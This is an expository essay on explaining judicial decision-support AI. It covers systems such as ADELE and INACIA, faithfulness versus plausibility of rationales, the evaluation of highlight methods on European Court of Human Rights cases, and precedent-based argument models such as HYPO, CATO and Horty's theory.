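# Explaining legal AI in the form of legal reasoning, and whether it makes judicial-support models accountable

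## Opaque models in court and what an explanation is supposed to do

A judicial decision-support system is software that gives a judge a score, prediction, analysis or draft, while the judge formally decides the case. Courts in several countries use or test such systems, often hoping to clear backlogs. Many newer systems use machine-learning models, which learn statistical patterns from past cases rather than follow rules written by lawyers. Because judges must give reasons for their decisions, researchers in law and computer science have looked for ways to make a model's output resemble legal reasoning. Their methods include highlighting passages in the case file, comparing the case with precedents, building models that proceed in legal steps, and having a language model write out reasons in prose.

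Suppose a tax judge has to rule on a small importer's claim. The tax authority refused to let the company deduct the value added tax (VAT) on a batch of goods because it doubted that the supplier had delivered them. The judge enters the company's request and main arguments into a program. It displays an 82 per cent probability that the court will uphold the request and highlights one sentence of the company's text, about signed delivery notes. A different product might instead print a short argument that the notes prove delivery and that the right to deduct follows. The judge can give the figure some weight, go back to the delivery notes, or disregard the output. The sensible choice depends on why the program highlighted that sentence. The sentence may have raised the score, or the program may have computed the score from something else, such as the name of the court, and then picked out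 a sentence of the kind that tax judges find relevant.

Such software takes several forms. Risk scores estimate what a person will do. Courts in several American states have used the best-known one, COMPAS, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, based on a questionnaire and the criminal record. COMPAS is a commercial tool, and its vendor treats the formula as a trade secret. Legal outcome prediction, the task in the tax example, means predicting a court's decision from a text or a list of facts about the case. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, generate text piece by piece and can summarise a file or draft a judgment. A bare score or prediction visibly lacks reasons, but a draft judgment includes them, so a reader may forget to ask whether they had anything to do with the result.

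### Systems in use and on trial

ADELE (Analytics for Decision of Legal Cases) comes closest to the tax example. The University of Bologna coordinated this EU-funded project, whose partners built a tool for Italian and Bulgarian cases on VAT and on trade marks and patents. According to *Training manual and project booklet* (Casarosa, Galli and colleagues, 2023), the user enters the request, at least one supporting claim and, optionally, an argument, and the tool gives the probability that the court will uphold the request. Its model learned from court decisions in which legal experts had marked up the requests, the facts and the result. The experts annotated more than 800 decisions for the project.

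ADELE gives no reasons for a particular prediction. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) uses it to illustrate a general explanation, which describes how a system usually works, rather than a specific explanation, which describes how it produced one output. Casarosa and colleagues suggest that users reword the claims and see how the probability changes, which shows that a wording matters but not why. The tool also lists similar cases, but a separate function finds these, mainly by counting shared citations, so a judge would be wrong to treat them as the grounds for the 82 per cent prediction.

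The ADELE project tested the tool with judges and court staff at events in both countries and ended in July 2023. It produced a prototype to show what is feasible, and Casarosa and colleagues state that judges cannot use it as working software. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ* (2026), which reproduces a Council of Europe list of AI in courts, still describes ADELE as a pilot or beta version.

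The Brazilian system INACIA does write reasons for a specific case, but it belongs to the Federal Court of Accounts, an audit court outside the ordinary judiciary that helps the National Congress oversee federal spending. Pereira, Assumpcao and colleagues (2024) estimate in *INACIA* that an auditor needs about 30 hours to review a complaint and write the "instruction", a document that sums up the case and recommends a ruling to the court's panel of judges. Their software drafts one in under 20 minutes. In a sample they print, the question is whether a complaint about a tender by the environmental agency IBAMA is of public interest. The generated explanation lists the alleged irregularities, states that they may, if proven, involve five kinds of risk, including damage to the treasury, restricted competition and fraud, and concludes that the complaint is admissible. It reads like an auditor's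 prose, but it would also fit many other complaints about tenders.

Two passages of an INACIA draft can look alike, and a reader of the finished document could not tell that one was written after its conclusion was reached and the other before. On urgency, a fixed rule determines that there is no danger in delay if the contract is already in force or if something has halted it. The language model only looks for those facts in the file, and it writes the passage after the rule has been applied. On the merits, the language model itself labels each allegation as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and it is instructed to write the explanatory paragraph before it gives the overall answer.

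Pereira and colleagues tested the drafts on 122 closed cases. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that the system also used for part of its work, turned each auditor's recommendations into a checklist and marked which items the draft contained. It then made a checklist from the draft and compared the auditor's recommendations against it. The combined score, which measures agreement with the auditors' recommendations, averaged 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores for individual cases ranged from 0 to 0.93. The team did not test whether the explanatory paragraphs reflect what produced the labels, although it presents them as a way for auditors to follow the system's reasoning.

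The court has since discarded that prototype. *ASSERTIA*, an undated article by Mitchell, Leite and colleagues on the court's staff, reports that the prototype's instructions matched the human ones in up to 40 per cent of cases, and that the trial convinced the court that auditors had to work interactively with the machine. The article never uses the name INACIA, but two of INACIA's authors also signed it, and NeuralMind and Terranova Consultoria, two firms that built INACIA, bid in the same procurement with *INA2* (2022). The successor, AssertIA, went to auditors as a pilot in March 2025, under a development contract that runs to October 2026, and Jornal Panorama Minas already counts it among tools in operation. It reverses the order of work, because the auditor states a conclusion first and the program then composes the legal argument for it. An auditor might write, for instance, that it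 is unreasonable to demand that bidders own an asphalt plant. The program also prepares a briefing on the case, with links to the pages it draws on.

Metikoš and van Domselaar, writing in December 2025, list two European systems that assist judges. The German system OLGA sorts cases, extracts metadata and searches for specific information across thousands of files. In a Dutch pilot, which they trace to the District Court of Rotterdam, language models help judges write verdicts in criminal cases. OLGA makes no predictions, so a judge who doubts its output can check the file. The Dutch drafts raise a harder problem, because a fluent passage on guilt or sentence may contain considerations that the judges never weighed.

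### Why a neural network is opaque, and why secrecy is another matter

An outcome predictor built on a large neural network first converts the words of the claim into long lists of numbers. These pass through many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, and the last layer produces a probability. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights, of which there may be billions, until the outputs fit the outcomes of past cases. Nobody chooses a weight for a legal reason, and usually no single weight stands for "delivery" or "good faith". An engineer could trace every multiplication and still have no short answer for the importer's lawyer who asks why the figure is 82 and not 40. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that such models may also pick up correlations that people find unintuitive, or treat similar cases very differently.

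Secrecy is a separate obstacle from complexity. A vendor can keep even a formula that any lawyer could work through by hand secret, and publishing every weight of a neural network can still leave the parties unable to understand it. A statute, a judge's order or a clause in the purchase contract can end secrecy. Metikoš and van Domselaar advise judiciaries to negotiate such clauses before they work with outside developers, and concede that developers may then charge more or decline the job. Such clauses do not make a complex model easier to understand. INACIA's prototype had both problems, since it ran on a very large network whose weights OpenAI does not publish.

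### The terms, applied to the tax case

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, generated in a separate step afterwards. In the tax case, the predictor outputs 82 per cent, and a second routine then highlights a sentence as the rationale, which is the part of the input text that the system presents as the basis for the prediction. One common routine, LIME, repeatedly makes slight changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results to find the features that mattered most. The resulting explanation is an approximation that may hold for this importer but fail for the next, and several contradictory explanations may fit the same model equally well.

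A model is interpretable by design if people can read and follow its own decision procedure. A predictor for VAT cases might add points for a valid invoice and for delivery notes, subtract points if the supplier has no staff or warehouse, and turn the total into a probability. The judge can check the sum herself, so she needs no second routine to explain it. Such models may miss patterns that a neural network would find, and they can take more work to build, though Metikoš and van Domselaar note that they are not less accurate in every setting.

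Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is the degree to which a competent person finds the explanation convincing, whether or not it is faithful. If someone deletes the highlighted sentence on delivery notes and the score stays at 82, then deletes the name of the court and the score drops to 55, the highlight was unfaithful. Any tax judge would still find it highly plausible, because the parties are disputing delivery. An explanation that pointed to the name of the court would look absurd to her, but it would be more useful, because she would know to ignore the score.

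A justification gives reasons that show a decision is legally right, whereas a causal account describes what produced it. In the importer's case, a justification would state the rule on deductions, find on the evidence that the supplier delivered the goods, and draw the conclusion. That argument could be sound even if the score came entirely from the name of the court, and a completely accurate account of how the score was produced might not justify the decision at all. In *Explainable AI and Law*, Richmond, Muddamsetty and colleagues (2023) warn against confusing the two, since lawyers expect an explanation to justify the outcome while computer scientists expect it to show how the system produced it. They examined the law of Germany, France, Denmark and the United Kingdom, as well as EU law and European human rights law, and found that none requires an exhaustive causal account of administrative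 decisions.

### Forecasting a case and classifying a finished judgment

All this assumes that the model predicts future decisions, but many published "prediction" studies do something easier. In *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions* (2023), Masha Medvedeva, Martijn Wieling and Michel Vols distinguish between forecasting future decisions, using material that exists before the court rules, and categorising published judgments. In categorisation studies, researchers remove the verdict from a judgment and have a model recover it from the remaining text, often the statement of facts.

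The court wrote that statement knowing how the case would end. A judge who has decided for the importer tends to write that the company "produced signed delivery notes for each consignment". Had she decided against it, she might have written that the company "claimed to have received the goods", and mentioned the notes only later, when explaining why they were unconvincing. A model can use these differences in wording to predict outcomes with respectable accuracy without analysing the dispute.

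Even a faithful explanation of such a model has the same problem. It shows which features of the court's account go with which result, and therefore how judges write up decisions they have already made, but it cannot show which features of the evidence would sway an undecided judge. Lawyers may well find the highlighted passages convincing, since the court wrote them to support its ruling.

ADELE has a similar problem. Its model was trained on requests and facts as they appear in finished judgments, but its users enter requests that no court has decided yet, so its predictions may be less reliable in use than on the test judgments. INACIA's developers tested their software on a more realistic task. They gave it the complaint and supporting documents, which existed before the auditor wrote anything, and compared its output with what the auditor later recommended.

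### Four uses of an explanation

Courts want explanations largely for accountability, which means that an identifiable person must answer for a decision to someone who can examine it and impose consequences. An explanation might support accountability in four ways, each with different requirements.

The judge can use the highlight to check the output. If it prompts her to reread the delivery notes, it is of some use even if it is unfaithful, because she can inspect the notes herself. Faithfulness becomes essential once she gives the 82 per cent figure independent weight. She then needs to know what the figure is based on, and a plausible sentence that had no influence on it will give her unfounded confidence.

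A litigant can use an explanation to contest a model's output. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to challenge an output and have the challenge considered, and it begins with knowing that the court used a program. European law now grants a right to an explanation in some such cases. General information about training data and error rates lets the tax authority's lawyer object to the tool itself, but to contest the importer's score she needs a faithful explanation of that score. Without one, Metikoš and van Domselaar observe, litigants may attack parameters that barely affect the output. The lawyer could spend her whole hearing on the delivery notes and never challenge the real error, which is the weight the model gives to the name of the court.

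When a higher court reviews the decision, it reads the judge's own reasons and asks whether they justify the result. A record of what the program showed the judge and what she did with it would help the court much more than a diagram of the model, because a judgment that cites the delivery notes reads the same whether she weighed them herself or simply followed the program's number.

An auditor of the software looks for systematic error, and a single case provides almost no evidence of it. The auditor would want thousands of scores alongside the eventual rulings, sorted by court, type of claim and type of party. Specific explanations could also help if they were faithful and someone had kept them. If a few hundred all pointed to the name of the court, the auditor would find the fault quickly. The stakes are higher than with one bad judge because, as Metikoš and van Domselaar argue, a flawed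 tool in wide use affects many litigants at once.

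## Highlighting the passages behind a prediction

A text classifier takes a document and returns a probability for each of a few labels, such as "violation" and "no violation". It returns nothing else, so a developer who wants to show a judge the rationale has to work backwards from the probability to find the words that led to it. The usual approach scores every word by its influence on the output and highlights the words or paragraphs with the highest scores. There are several ways to compute the scores, and they can highlight different sentences of the same claim.

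### Tracing the output to words

Highlighting passages by their attention weights takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates these weights for every prediction. Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, represent each word partly by mixing in information from other words, and the attention weights set the proportions of the mix. But a large weight shows only that a word went into the mix, and later layers may make little use of it. In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, Santosh, Xu and colleagues (2022) followed earlier critics of attention-based explanations and used gradients instead.

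A gradient measures how much the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed very slightly. Integrated gradients, the version Santosh and colleagues chose, adds up these measurements along a path from a blank input to the real text.

In the deletion method, a program removes a word or sentence, runs the classifier again and records the change in the score. This can fail when the text repeats information. If the importer in the VAT case mentions the signed delivery notes in two sentences, deleting either one may leave the score at 82 per cent because the other remains, and both will then look irrelevant. LIME's approximation partly avoids this because it uses many versions of the text with different words altered.

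These methods often highlight single, disconnected words. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, object that "good" means something else after "not", and that even when there is no "not", only the neighbouring words can show this. Similarly, a tax judge who sees "delivery" highlighted can't tell from the highlight alone whether the text says "proof of delivery" or "no proof of delivery".

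### A learned mask, and a method chosen for each case

Brinner and Zarrieß's own method, MaRC (mask-based rationale creation), searches for a short text that could stand in for the whole document. It gives each word a mask value λ between 0 and 1. At 1 the word stays, at 0 the program replaces it with filler that the classifier learned to ignore during training, and in between it blends the two:

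$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)b$$

Here *x* is the original text, *b* is the filler and x̃ is the masked text. Reversing the mask gives the complement x̃ᶜ, which keeps what the masked text leaves out. The program then adjusts the mask in many small steps to minimise

$$-L(\tilde{x},c) + L(\tilde{x}^{c},c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

*L* is the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to label *c*. The first term rewards a mask if the retained words still produce the label, and the second penalises it if the discarded words do too. Ω_λ penalises long rationales. Ω_σ favours connected passages. Each word's weight spreads to its neighbours, and this term rewards a wide spread, so keeping "delivery" tends to keep the words around it.

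In *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) argue that no single method of scoring words works best on every text. Their method, ISR (instance-specific rationale extraction), therefore scores the words of each text with several methods and forms candidate rationales of different lengths. It then reruns the classifier with each candidate deleted and keeps the one whose deletion changes the output most. They tested ISR on sentiment classification, news articles, biomedical abstracts and reading-comprehension questions, but not on legal texts.

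Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, had to change both methods before applying them to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Brinner and Zarrieß had used MaRC to explain the correct label, but Namazov and colleagues used it to explain the predicted label, since a court using such a tool would not know the correct one. They also had ISR extract several passages per case, each an unbroken run of at least five tokens (words or parts of words), because a single short passage rarely decides a legal case.

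### Measuring sufficiency and comprehensiveness

To test whether a rationale is faithful, researchers commonly run the classifier on the rationale alone and on the text without it. A sufficient rationale produces nearly the same confidence as the full text. A comprehensive one contains the information that the classifier needs, so confidence falls sharply when it is gone. Let *p*(full) be the classifier's confidence in its predicted label on the full text, *p*(R) its confidence on the rationale alone, *p*(without R) its confidence on the rest, and *p*(empty) its confidence on a text with all the content masked. Then

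$$\text{Suff}(R) = 1 - \max(0,\ p(\text{full}) - p(R))$$

$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(R) - \text{Suff}(\text{empty})}{1 - \text{Suff}(\text{empty})}$$

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\max(0,\ p(\text{full}) - p(\text{without } R))}{1 - \text{Suff}(\text{empty})}$$

Suppose the classifier's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.75 on the rationale alone, 0.60 with the rationale removed and 0.50 on an empty text. Suff(R) is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, and Suff(empty) is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Normalised sufficiency is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, and normalised comprehensiveness is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The full text raises confidence by 0.40 over an empty text. The rationale alone produces five-eighths of that gain, and removing it from the full text eliminates three-quarters of the gain.

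The empty text matters because some classifiers favour one label even with no input. If *p*(empty) were 0.88, almost any passage would seem sufficient without the correction. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), who proposed the correction in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, also warn that passages marked by people do not necessarily score well on either measure. A lawyer marks what ought to decide the case, but the classifier may have used something else.

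These measures remove words from a text, which can leave it unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Brinner and Zarrieß note that neural networks can behave unpredictably on such inputs. Some of the drop in confidence may therefore come from the damage to the text rather than the loss of those particular words.

### What earlier Strasbourg models picked up

The Strasbourg court hears complaints by individuals that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments set out the facts in numbered paragraphs, which makes them convenient for this research. In *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization*, Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2021) used about 11,000 of these judgments to build a classifier. One part of the network picks roughly 30 per cent of the paragraphs, and another makes the prediction from those alone. The separation is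 imperfect because the representation of each paragraph already contains some information from the others.

The task was also easier than predicting a judgment, because the model had to identify which articles of the Convention the applicant claimed the state had violated, not whether the court agreed. For 50 cases, a lawyer with Strasbourg experience marked the paragraphs that supported the allegations. The best version of the model matched the lawyer on 54 per cent of its top-ranked paragraphs, against 35 per cent for paragraphs chosen at random. It treated mentions of medical examinations as support for a claim under Article 3, the prohibition of torture, even when the paragraph contained no concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

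Santosh and colleagues found cruder cues in models that predict violations. Many came from how an older dataset handled inadmissible cases, which the court rejects on formal grounds, such as a late complaint, without deciding whether a violation occurred. The dataset labelled these cases "no violation", and they made up about 2,600 of its 7,000 training cases. Their statements of facts almost always begin with a standard sentence naming the applicant and the lawyer who represented them. In other judgments, that information appears in a separate section, which the dataset left out. The word "represented" therefore became a sign of "no violation", and when the researchers inserted it into the facts of a case with a violation, the prediction changed to "no violation".

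Paragraph numbers also revealed the label, because the facts start at a lower number when no other section comes before them. A model trained with the numbers had an F1 score of about 81 out of 100, which fell to 51 when the researchers removed the numbers from the test cases. F1 combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, averaged here over the two labels.

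To reduce such effects, Santosh and colleagues used simple decision trees to find words that predicted the outcome, and asked a Strasbourg expert which of them were legally irrelevant. They then trained the classifier so that a second network could not recover the irrelevant words, the length of the facts or the identity of the accused state from its internal representations. On the test cases for predicting any violation, the overlap between the model's highest-scoring paragraphs and those the expert chose rose from 30 to 34 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for paragraphs chosen at random. Overlap stayed below 50 per cent on every task. F1 scores hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at them would have had no reason to prefer the corrected model.

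Namazov and colleagues checked the labels in both datasets. In the one that Chalkidis and two co-authors published in 2019, only 1,143 of the 5,263 cases marked as non-violations were labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, and some contained violations that the original keyword search had missed because the court's conclusion did not use the expected words. In the dataset released with the 2021 study, 1,005 of the 1,045 non-violation labels were correct. The errors therefore cast far more doubt on results from the 2019 data than on the 2021 rationales.

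For their own dataset, they collected about 390,000 records from the court's public database, up to December 2025, and kept 89,000 usable English documents. A legal expert helped them write filters to exclude cases that were inadmissible, struck out or outside the court's jurisdiction. They also dropped cases in which the court found the same article both violated and not violated. This left 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. The experiments used all 1,573 cases without a violation and an equal number with one, chosen to keep a similar spread of articles and years.

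Hindsight remains a problem even when the labels are correct. Court staff draft the facts during the proceedings, but Santosh and colleagues point out that the court finalises them only after reaching its decision.

### High scores and unconvinced lawyers

Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a transformer already trained on legal text. It accepts at most 512 tokens at once, so they split each case into chunks and added a layer that combines them. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored higher on Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life (0.83), than on Article 6, the right to a fair trial (0.76). They then compared the rationales from MaRC, ISR and the individual scoring methods. The table gives some of the results.

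| Method | Normalised sufficiency | Normalised comprehensiveness | F1 on rationales alone | F1 with rationales removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC scores clearly highest on the two faithfulness measures, partly because it searches for a mask that does well on almost exactly these quantities. ISR looks for the deletion with the largest effect, and it beats random selection by a wide margin only on comprehensiveness, which measures that effect. Deleting randomly chosen words already removes nearly half of the confidence the classifier gained from the text, so a comprehensiveness of 0.45 is almost no evidence that a method found the right words.

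The last two columns rank the methods differently. Passages chosen by attention come close to the full text in F1, but their sufficiency is no better than chance. Namazov and colleagues explain that F1 measures only whether the label is right, while the faithfulness measures use the classifier's confidence. In a further test, they removed the same share of top-scoring words for every method, so that long rationales gained no advantage, and retrained the classifier on the rest. Attention did best, and ISR beat MaRC. A vendor claiming its highlights are faithful could therefore choose the test that suits its method.

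None of these tests involves a lawyer. Namazov and colleagues note that an earlier comparison of explanation methods, by Staliunaite, Valvoda and Satoh in 2024, included a qualitative analysis but no legal experts. They took ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five under Article 6 and five under Article 8. One expert, who knew the article and the result but saw only the facts, marked the passages that supported the result. A second expert then judged three sets of passages for each case, one from the first expert, one from MaRC and one from ISR, making 30 sets in all. The second expert saw only the extracted passages and judged whether those in each set together supported the finding of a violation and whether they were sufficient to infer one.

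MaRC's passages failed on both counts in seven of the ten cases, and ISR's in nine. The evaluator found many of them too broken to read, with nouns without verbs, clauses without subjects and scraps such as "stated that, based". In *Malayevy v. Russia*, a dispute over a flat, ISR extracted 25 fragments, including "the city . 6 . on an" and "enforcement proceedings . 18 . on 30". A reader can guess that someone faced eviction in Moscow, but not what the authorities did wrong. The first expert had marked whole paragraphs or long unbroken parts of them, which kept the order of events intact. Those passages were far more sufficient than MaRC's, although they were shorter in total (3,959 tokens against 5,183).

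More than half of the *Malayevy* fragments span a paragraph number, one of the cues that misled the older models. The classifier may have learned to use the numbers again, or ISR may cut the text badly. Namazov and colleagues left the numbers in and report no test without them, so the fragments do not show whether the explanation or the classifier is at fault.

A judge would normally see highlights within the full document, so the test may have been unfair to the software. An earlier round of the study partly answers this objection. In that round, the experts judged passages from five cases one at a time and could consult the rest of each case to understand the story. By majority vote, they found that only 13 of 159 passages from MaRC and 8 of 170 from ISR supported the outcome. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.73 for MaRC and 0.53 for ISR. Namazov and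 colleagues later dropped this method because single passages conveyed so little about the outcome.

Expert review cost them thousands of euros, so they also tried the language models Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 as evaluators. They compared the models' answers with the expert's using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The best result was 0.40, for Llama on sufficiency without examples, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. Gemma's agreement on support was −0.23 without examples. Giving the models four of the expert's assessments as examples helped Gemma but made Llama worse. All three models agreed with the expert that the *Malayevy* fragments were useless, so they could recognise an obvious failure but were unreliable over the whole set.

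The study covers only ten cases, so the gap between seven failures and nine is too small to rank MaRC above ISR. All ten cases ended in a violation, so highlights for the opposite outcome remain untested. A single expert gave the final verdicts, and lawyers can differ over which facts matter. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) examines such disagreements, using passages that experts marked in 40 Strasbourg cases. The three language-model judges date from 2024 or earlier, and Namazov and colleagues deliberately used only models whose weights anyone can download, so the low agreement may not hold for newer models. LEGAL-BERT, published in 2020, is also an older type of model, which outputs a label and no text. MaRC needs access to the classifier's gradients, which a court that rents a closed commercial model would not normally have. The failure of these rationales is good evidence against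 using this combination of classifier and highlighter in court, but weaker evidence about other systems that mark text.

### Why a faithful highlight may be no use to a lawyer

Better software could probably fix the broken fragments by highlighting whole paragraphs, as Chalkidis and colleagues did, or by extending each passage to the end of the sentence. A more basic problem would remain, because a highlight shows which words moved the score but not which legal rule connects them to the outcome.

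Suppose a classifier predicts a violation of Article 3 in a complaint of police violence and highlights a paragraph about a medical examination. Suppose also that the highlight is perfectly faithful, meaning that the prediction disappears without the paragraph and survives on the paragraph alone. A lawyer can think of several reasons why the examination might matter. The doctor may have recorded injuries that the applicant did not have before the arrest. The examination may have come so late that the authorities failed in their duty to investigate. Or it may have found no injuries, which would help the government. The classifier may have used none of these reasons. As Chalkidis and colleagues found, it may respond to medical vocabulary itself, because such words are common in Article 3 cases.

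A judge would have to name the rule, say what the doctor found and explain why that finding meets the rule's conditions. The government's lawyer could then attack any of these steps, for instance by arguing that the injuries were older than the arrest. A highlighted paragraph gives the lawyer no steps to attack. She can argue that the paragraph is irrelevant, but the judge can reply with any legal argument that makes it relevant, and nobody will know whether that argument played any part in the prediction.

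The same facts can also support opposite results, depending on the doctrine the court applies. Santosh and colleagues describe how the Strasbourg court may hold a state responsible by stressing what its authorities failed to do, or clear it by stressing their efforts to comply with the Convention. Many files contain evidence of both. If a program highlights a paragraph on a reform that came two years late, the judge still has to decide whether the reform or the delay counts.

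Faithful highlights are useful when they expose a bad cue, like the name of the court in the tax case. Santosh and colleagues used them in roughly this way. But recognizing a bad cue takes someone who knows both the court's drafting habits and the dataset, because "represented" looks harmless to anyone who does not know that its presence marked a case as inadmissible.

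## Explaining a prediction by comparison with precedents

An explanation by precedent is meant to show which side a fact helps and how much weight it carries relative to the rest of the file, which a highlighted paragraph does not show. It compares the new case with decided ones and gives reasons why the similarities matter more than the differences, as an advocate does when she relies on an earlier judgment. A bare list of similar cases, like the one ADELE prints for its VAT disputes, does not include these reasons. According to *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), an explanation of this type should ideally address why the decision went one way and not the other.

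### How HYPO and CATO argue from cases

Research on such arguments began long before efforts to explain neural networks. Rissland and Ashley built the pioneering program, HYPO, for American trade-secret disputes, in which one company (the plaintiff) accuses another (the defendant) of misusing its confidential information. No clear rule decides who wins, so courts weigh the circumstances, which HYPO represents as factors. A factor is a typical fact pattern that favours one side in a type of legal dispute. A signed nondisclosure agreement favours the plaintiff, and the plaintiff's disclosure of the secret to outsiders favours the defendant, but neither fact settles the case alone.

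HYPO also used dimensions, which vary by degree. One dimension is the number of outsiders who learned the secret, since each additional outsider helps the defendant. CATO, a later program by Aleven, describes a dispute using 26 factors that are either present or absent. Zhang and Ashley (2026) list all 26 in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* and look for traces of them inside language models.

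In HYPO, the plaintiff's side opens by citing a precedent that a plaintiff won and that shares at least one pro-plaintiff factor with the new case. The defendant's side can distinguish the precedent by pointing to a factor that helped the plaintiff then and is missing now, or to one that helps the defendant now and was missing then. It can also cite a counterexample, a precedent that a defendant won. CATO added a way to reply to a distinction, by grouping factors under more abstract ones. For example, if the precedent involved deception and the new case involves bribery, the plaintiff can answer that both are questionable ways to obtain a secret.

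These programs produce arguments for both sides and let the reader choose between them. The philosopher John Horty worked out when precedents require a judge to decide for one side.

### When a precedent forces the outcome

Precedential constraint applies when past decisions force the outcome of a new case. The table describes a precedent and two new cases using CATO's factors.

| | For the plaintiff | For the defendant |
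|---|---|---|
| Precedent, won by the plaintiff | F4 (defendant signed a nondisclosure agreement), F6 (plaintiff took security measures) | F1 (plaintiff disclosed the information in negotiations), F16 (reverse engineering could reveal it) |
| Case A | F4, F6, F21 (defendant knew the information was confidential) | F1 |
| Case B | F6 | F1 |

In Horty's result model, the precedent stands for a single proposition: all the winner's factors together outweigh all the loser's. Let *W* and *L* be the winner's and loser's factors in the precedent, and *W′* and *L′* the factors for the same two sides in the new case. The precedent forces the same outcome if

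$$W \subseteq W' \quad\text{and}\quad L' \subseteq L$$

where ⊆ means "is contained in". Case A meets both conditions. It has F4 and F6, and the only point for the defendant, F1, was already present when the plaintiff won. Lawyers call this reasoning *a fortiori*: if the weaker claim succeeded, the stronger one must succeed too.

Case B fails the first condition because F4 is missing. The judge may still find for the plaintiff, but the precedent does not oblige her to. The absence of F16 in Case B ought to help the plaintiff, but the result model cannot weigh one missing factor against another.

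The reason model takes the earlier judge's own reasons into account. Suppose she wrote that the security measures alone justified the result, despite the disclosure and the possibility of reverse engineering. Her reason *R* is then F6, and the first condition becomes easier to meet:

$$R \subseteq W' \quad\text{and}\quad L' \subseteq L$$

The precedent now requires a decision for the plaintiff in Case B. To find for the defendant, a judge would have to hold that F1 outweighs F6, although the earlier judge held that F6 outweighs F1 and F16 together. If the earlier judge had relied on F4 instead, a judge could decide Case B either way. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the judge's reason contains every factor that favours the winning side.

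The reason model also limits how a judge may depart from a precedent. If Case B also includes F10, disclosure to outsiders, which favors the defendant, the precedent no longer forces an outcome. But a judge who finds for the defendant must include F10 in her reason. If she relied on F1 alone, she would contradict the earlier ruling, even though the result is permissible.

Liu and colleagues connect this theory to classifiers by treating a classifier as a function that assigns every possible combination of factors to the plaintiff, the defendant or neither. They require that adding factors for the winner or removing factors for the loser never changes the outcome. They then prove that a set of precedents is consistent exactly when some such classifier agrees with all of them. In the reason model, the classifier must agree with a reduced version of each precedent, containing only the judge's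 stated reason and all the opposing factors. In the example, the reduced precedent has F6 against F1 and F16, without the nondisclosure agreement.

Ordinary training does not guarantee that a neural network will behave this way. A network might switch its prediction from the plaintiff to the defendant when someone adds a nondisclosure agreement to the file, and then no consistent set of precedents could reproduce its outputs.

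### From training data to an argument game

In *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, Prakken and Ratsma (2022) apply the theory to black-box classifiers. They treat each training example as a precedent, with its features as the facts and its label as the verdict. The new input becomes a new case, and the program has to defend the classifier's output as the verdict. The method needs the training data and the output but no access to the classifier's inner workings, so a court could use it on rented software if the vendor handed over the data.

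Each feature also needs a direction, meaning which outcome its higher values favour. An expert can decide this. In their experiments, Prakken and Ratsma used correlations instead. If a feature tended to be higher among examples with a certain outcome, they counted higher values in favour of that outcome.

The method relies on the result model. *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) explains that training examples readily fit that model but do not fit the reason model. A row of data records the outcome but usually not the judge's reason, even when the data come from real judgments.

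The program then plays both sides of a game between a proponent, who defends the output, and an opponent, who attacks it. Prakken and Ratsma illustrate it with another trade-secret dispute. The plaintiff's case is supported by the defendant's bribery of an employee and the plaintiff's own security measures. The defendant can point out that reverse engineering could reveal the secret and that the plaintiff had disclosed it to outsiders. The classifier predicts a win for the plaintiff, and no precedent forces either result.

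The proponent opens with a precedent that a plaintiff won, in which deception and security measures outweighed disclosure to outsiders and the availability of the information elsewhere. This precedent must be a "best" one, which means that no other precedent with the same outcome differs from the new case in only some of the same respects, counting only differences that weaken the argument.

The opponent can attack the comparison in three ways. First, nobody deceived the plaintiff in the current case, unlike in the precedent. Second, the possibility of reverse engineering favors the defendant and was absent from the precedent. Third, the defendant in another precedent won despite having bribed an employee.

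The proponent answers the first attack by arguing that bribery can take the place of deception, since both are questionable means. It answers the second by arguing that reverse engineering can take the place of availability elsewhere, since either way the information was within reach. It could also have argued that the bribery cancels out the reverse engineering, perhaps because the law values honesty above competition. The two substitutions edit the cited precedent so that it has exactly the factors of the new case and would force the predicted result. The proponent plays this edited version against the counterexample, and the opponent has no move left.

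The explanation is the whole exchange, including an answer to every possible attack. A judge who reads it can see that the case for the plaintiff depends on two assumptions and can reject either.

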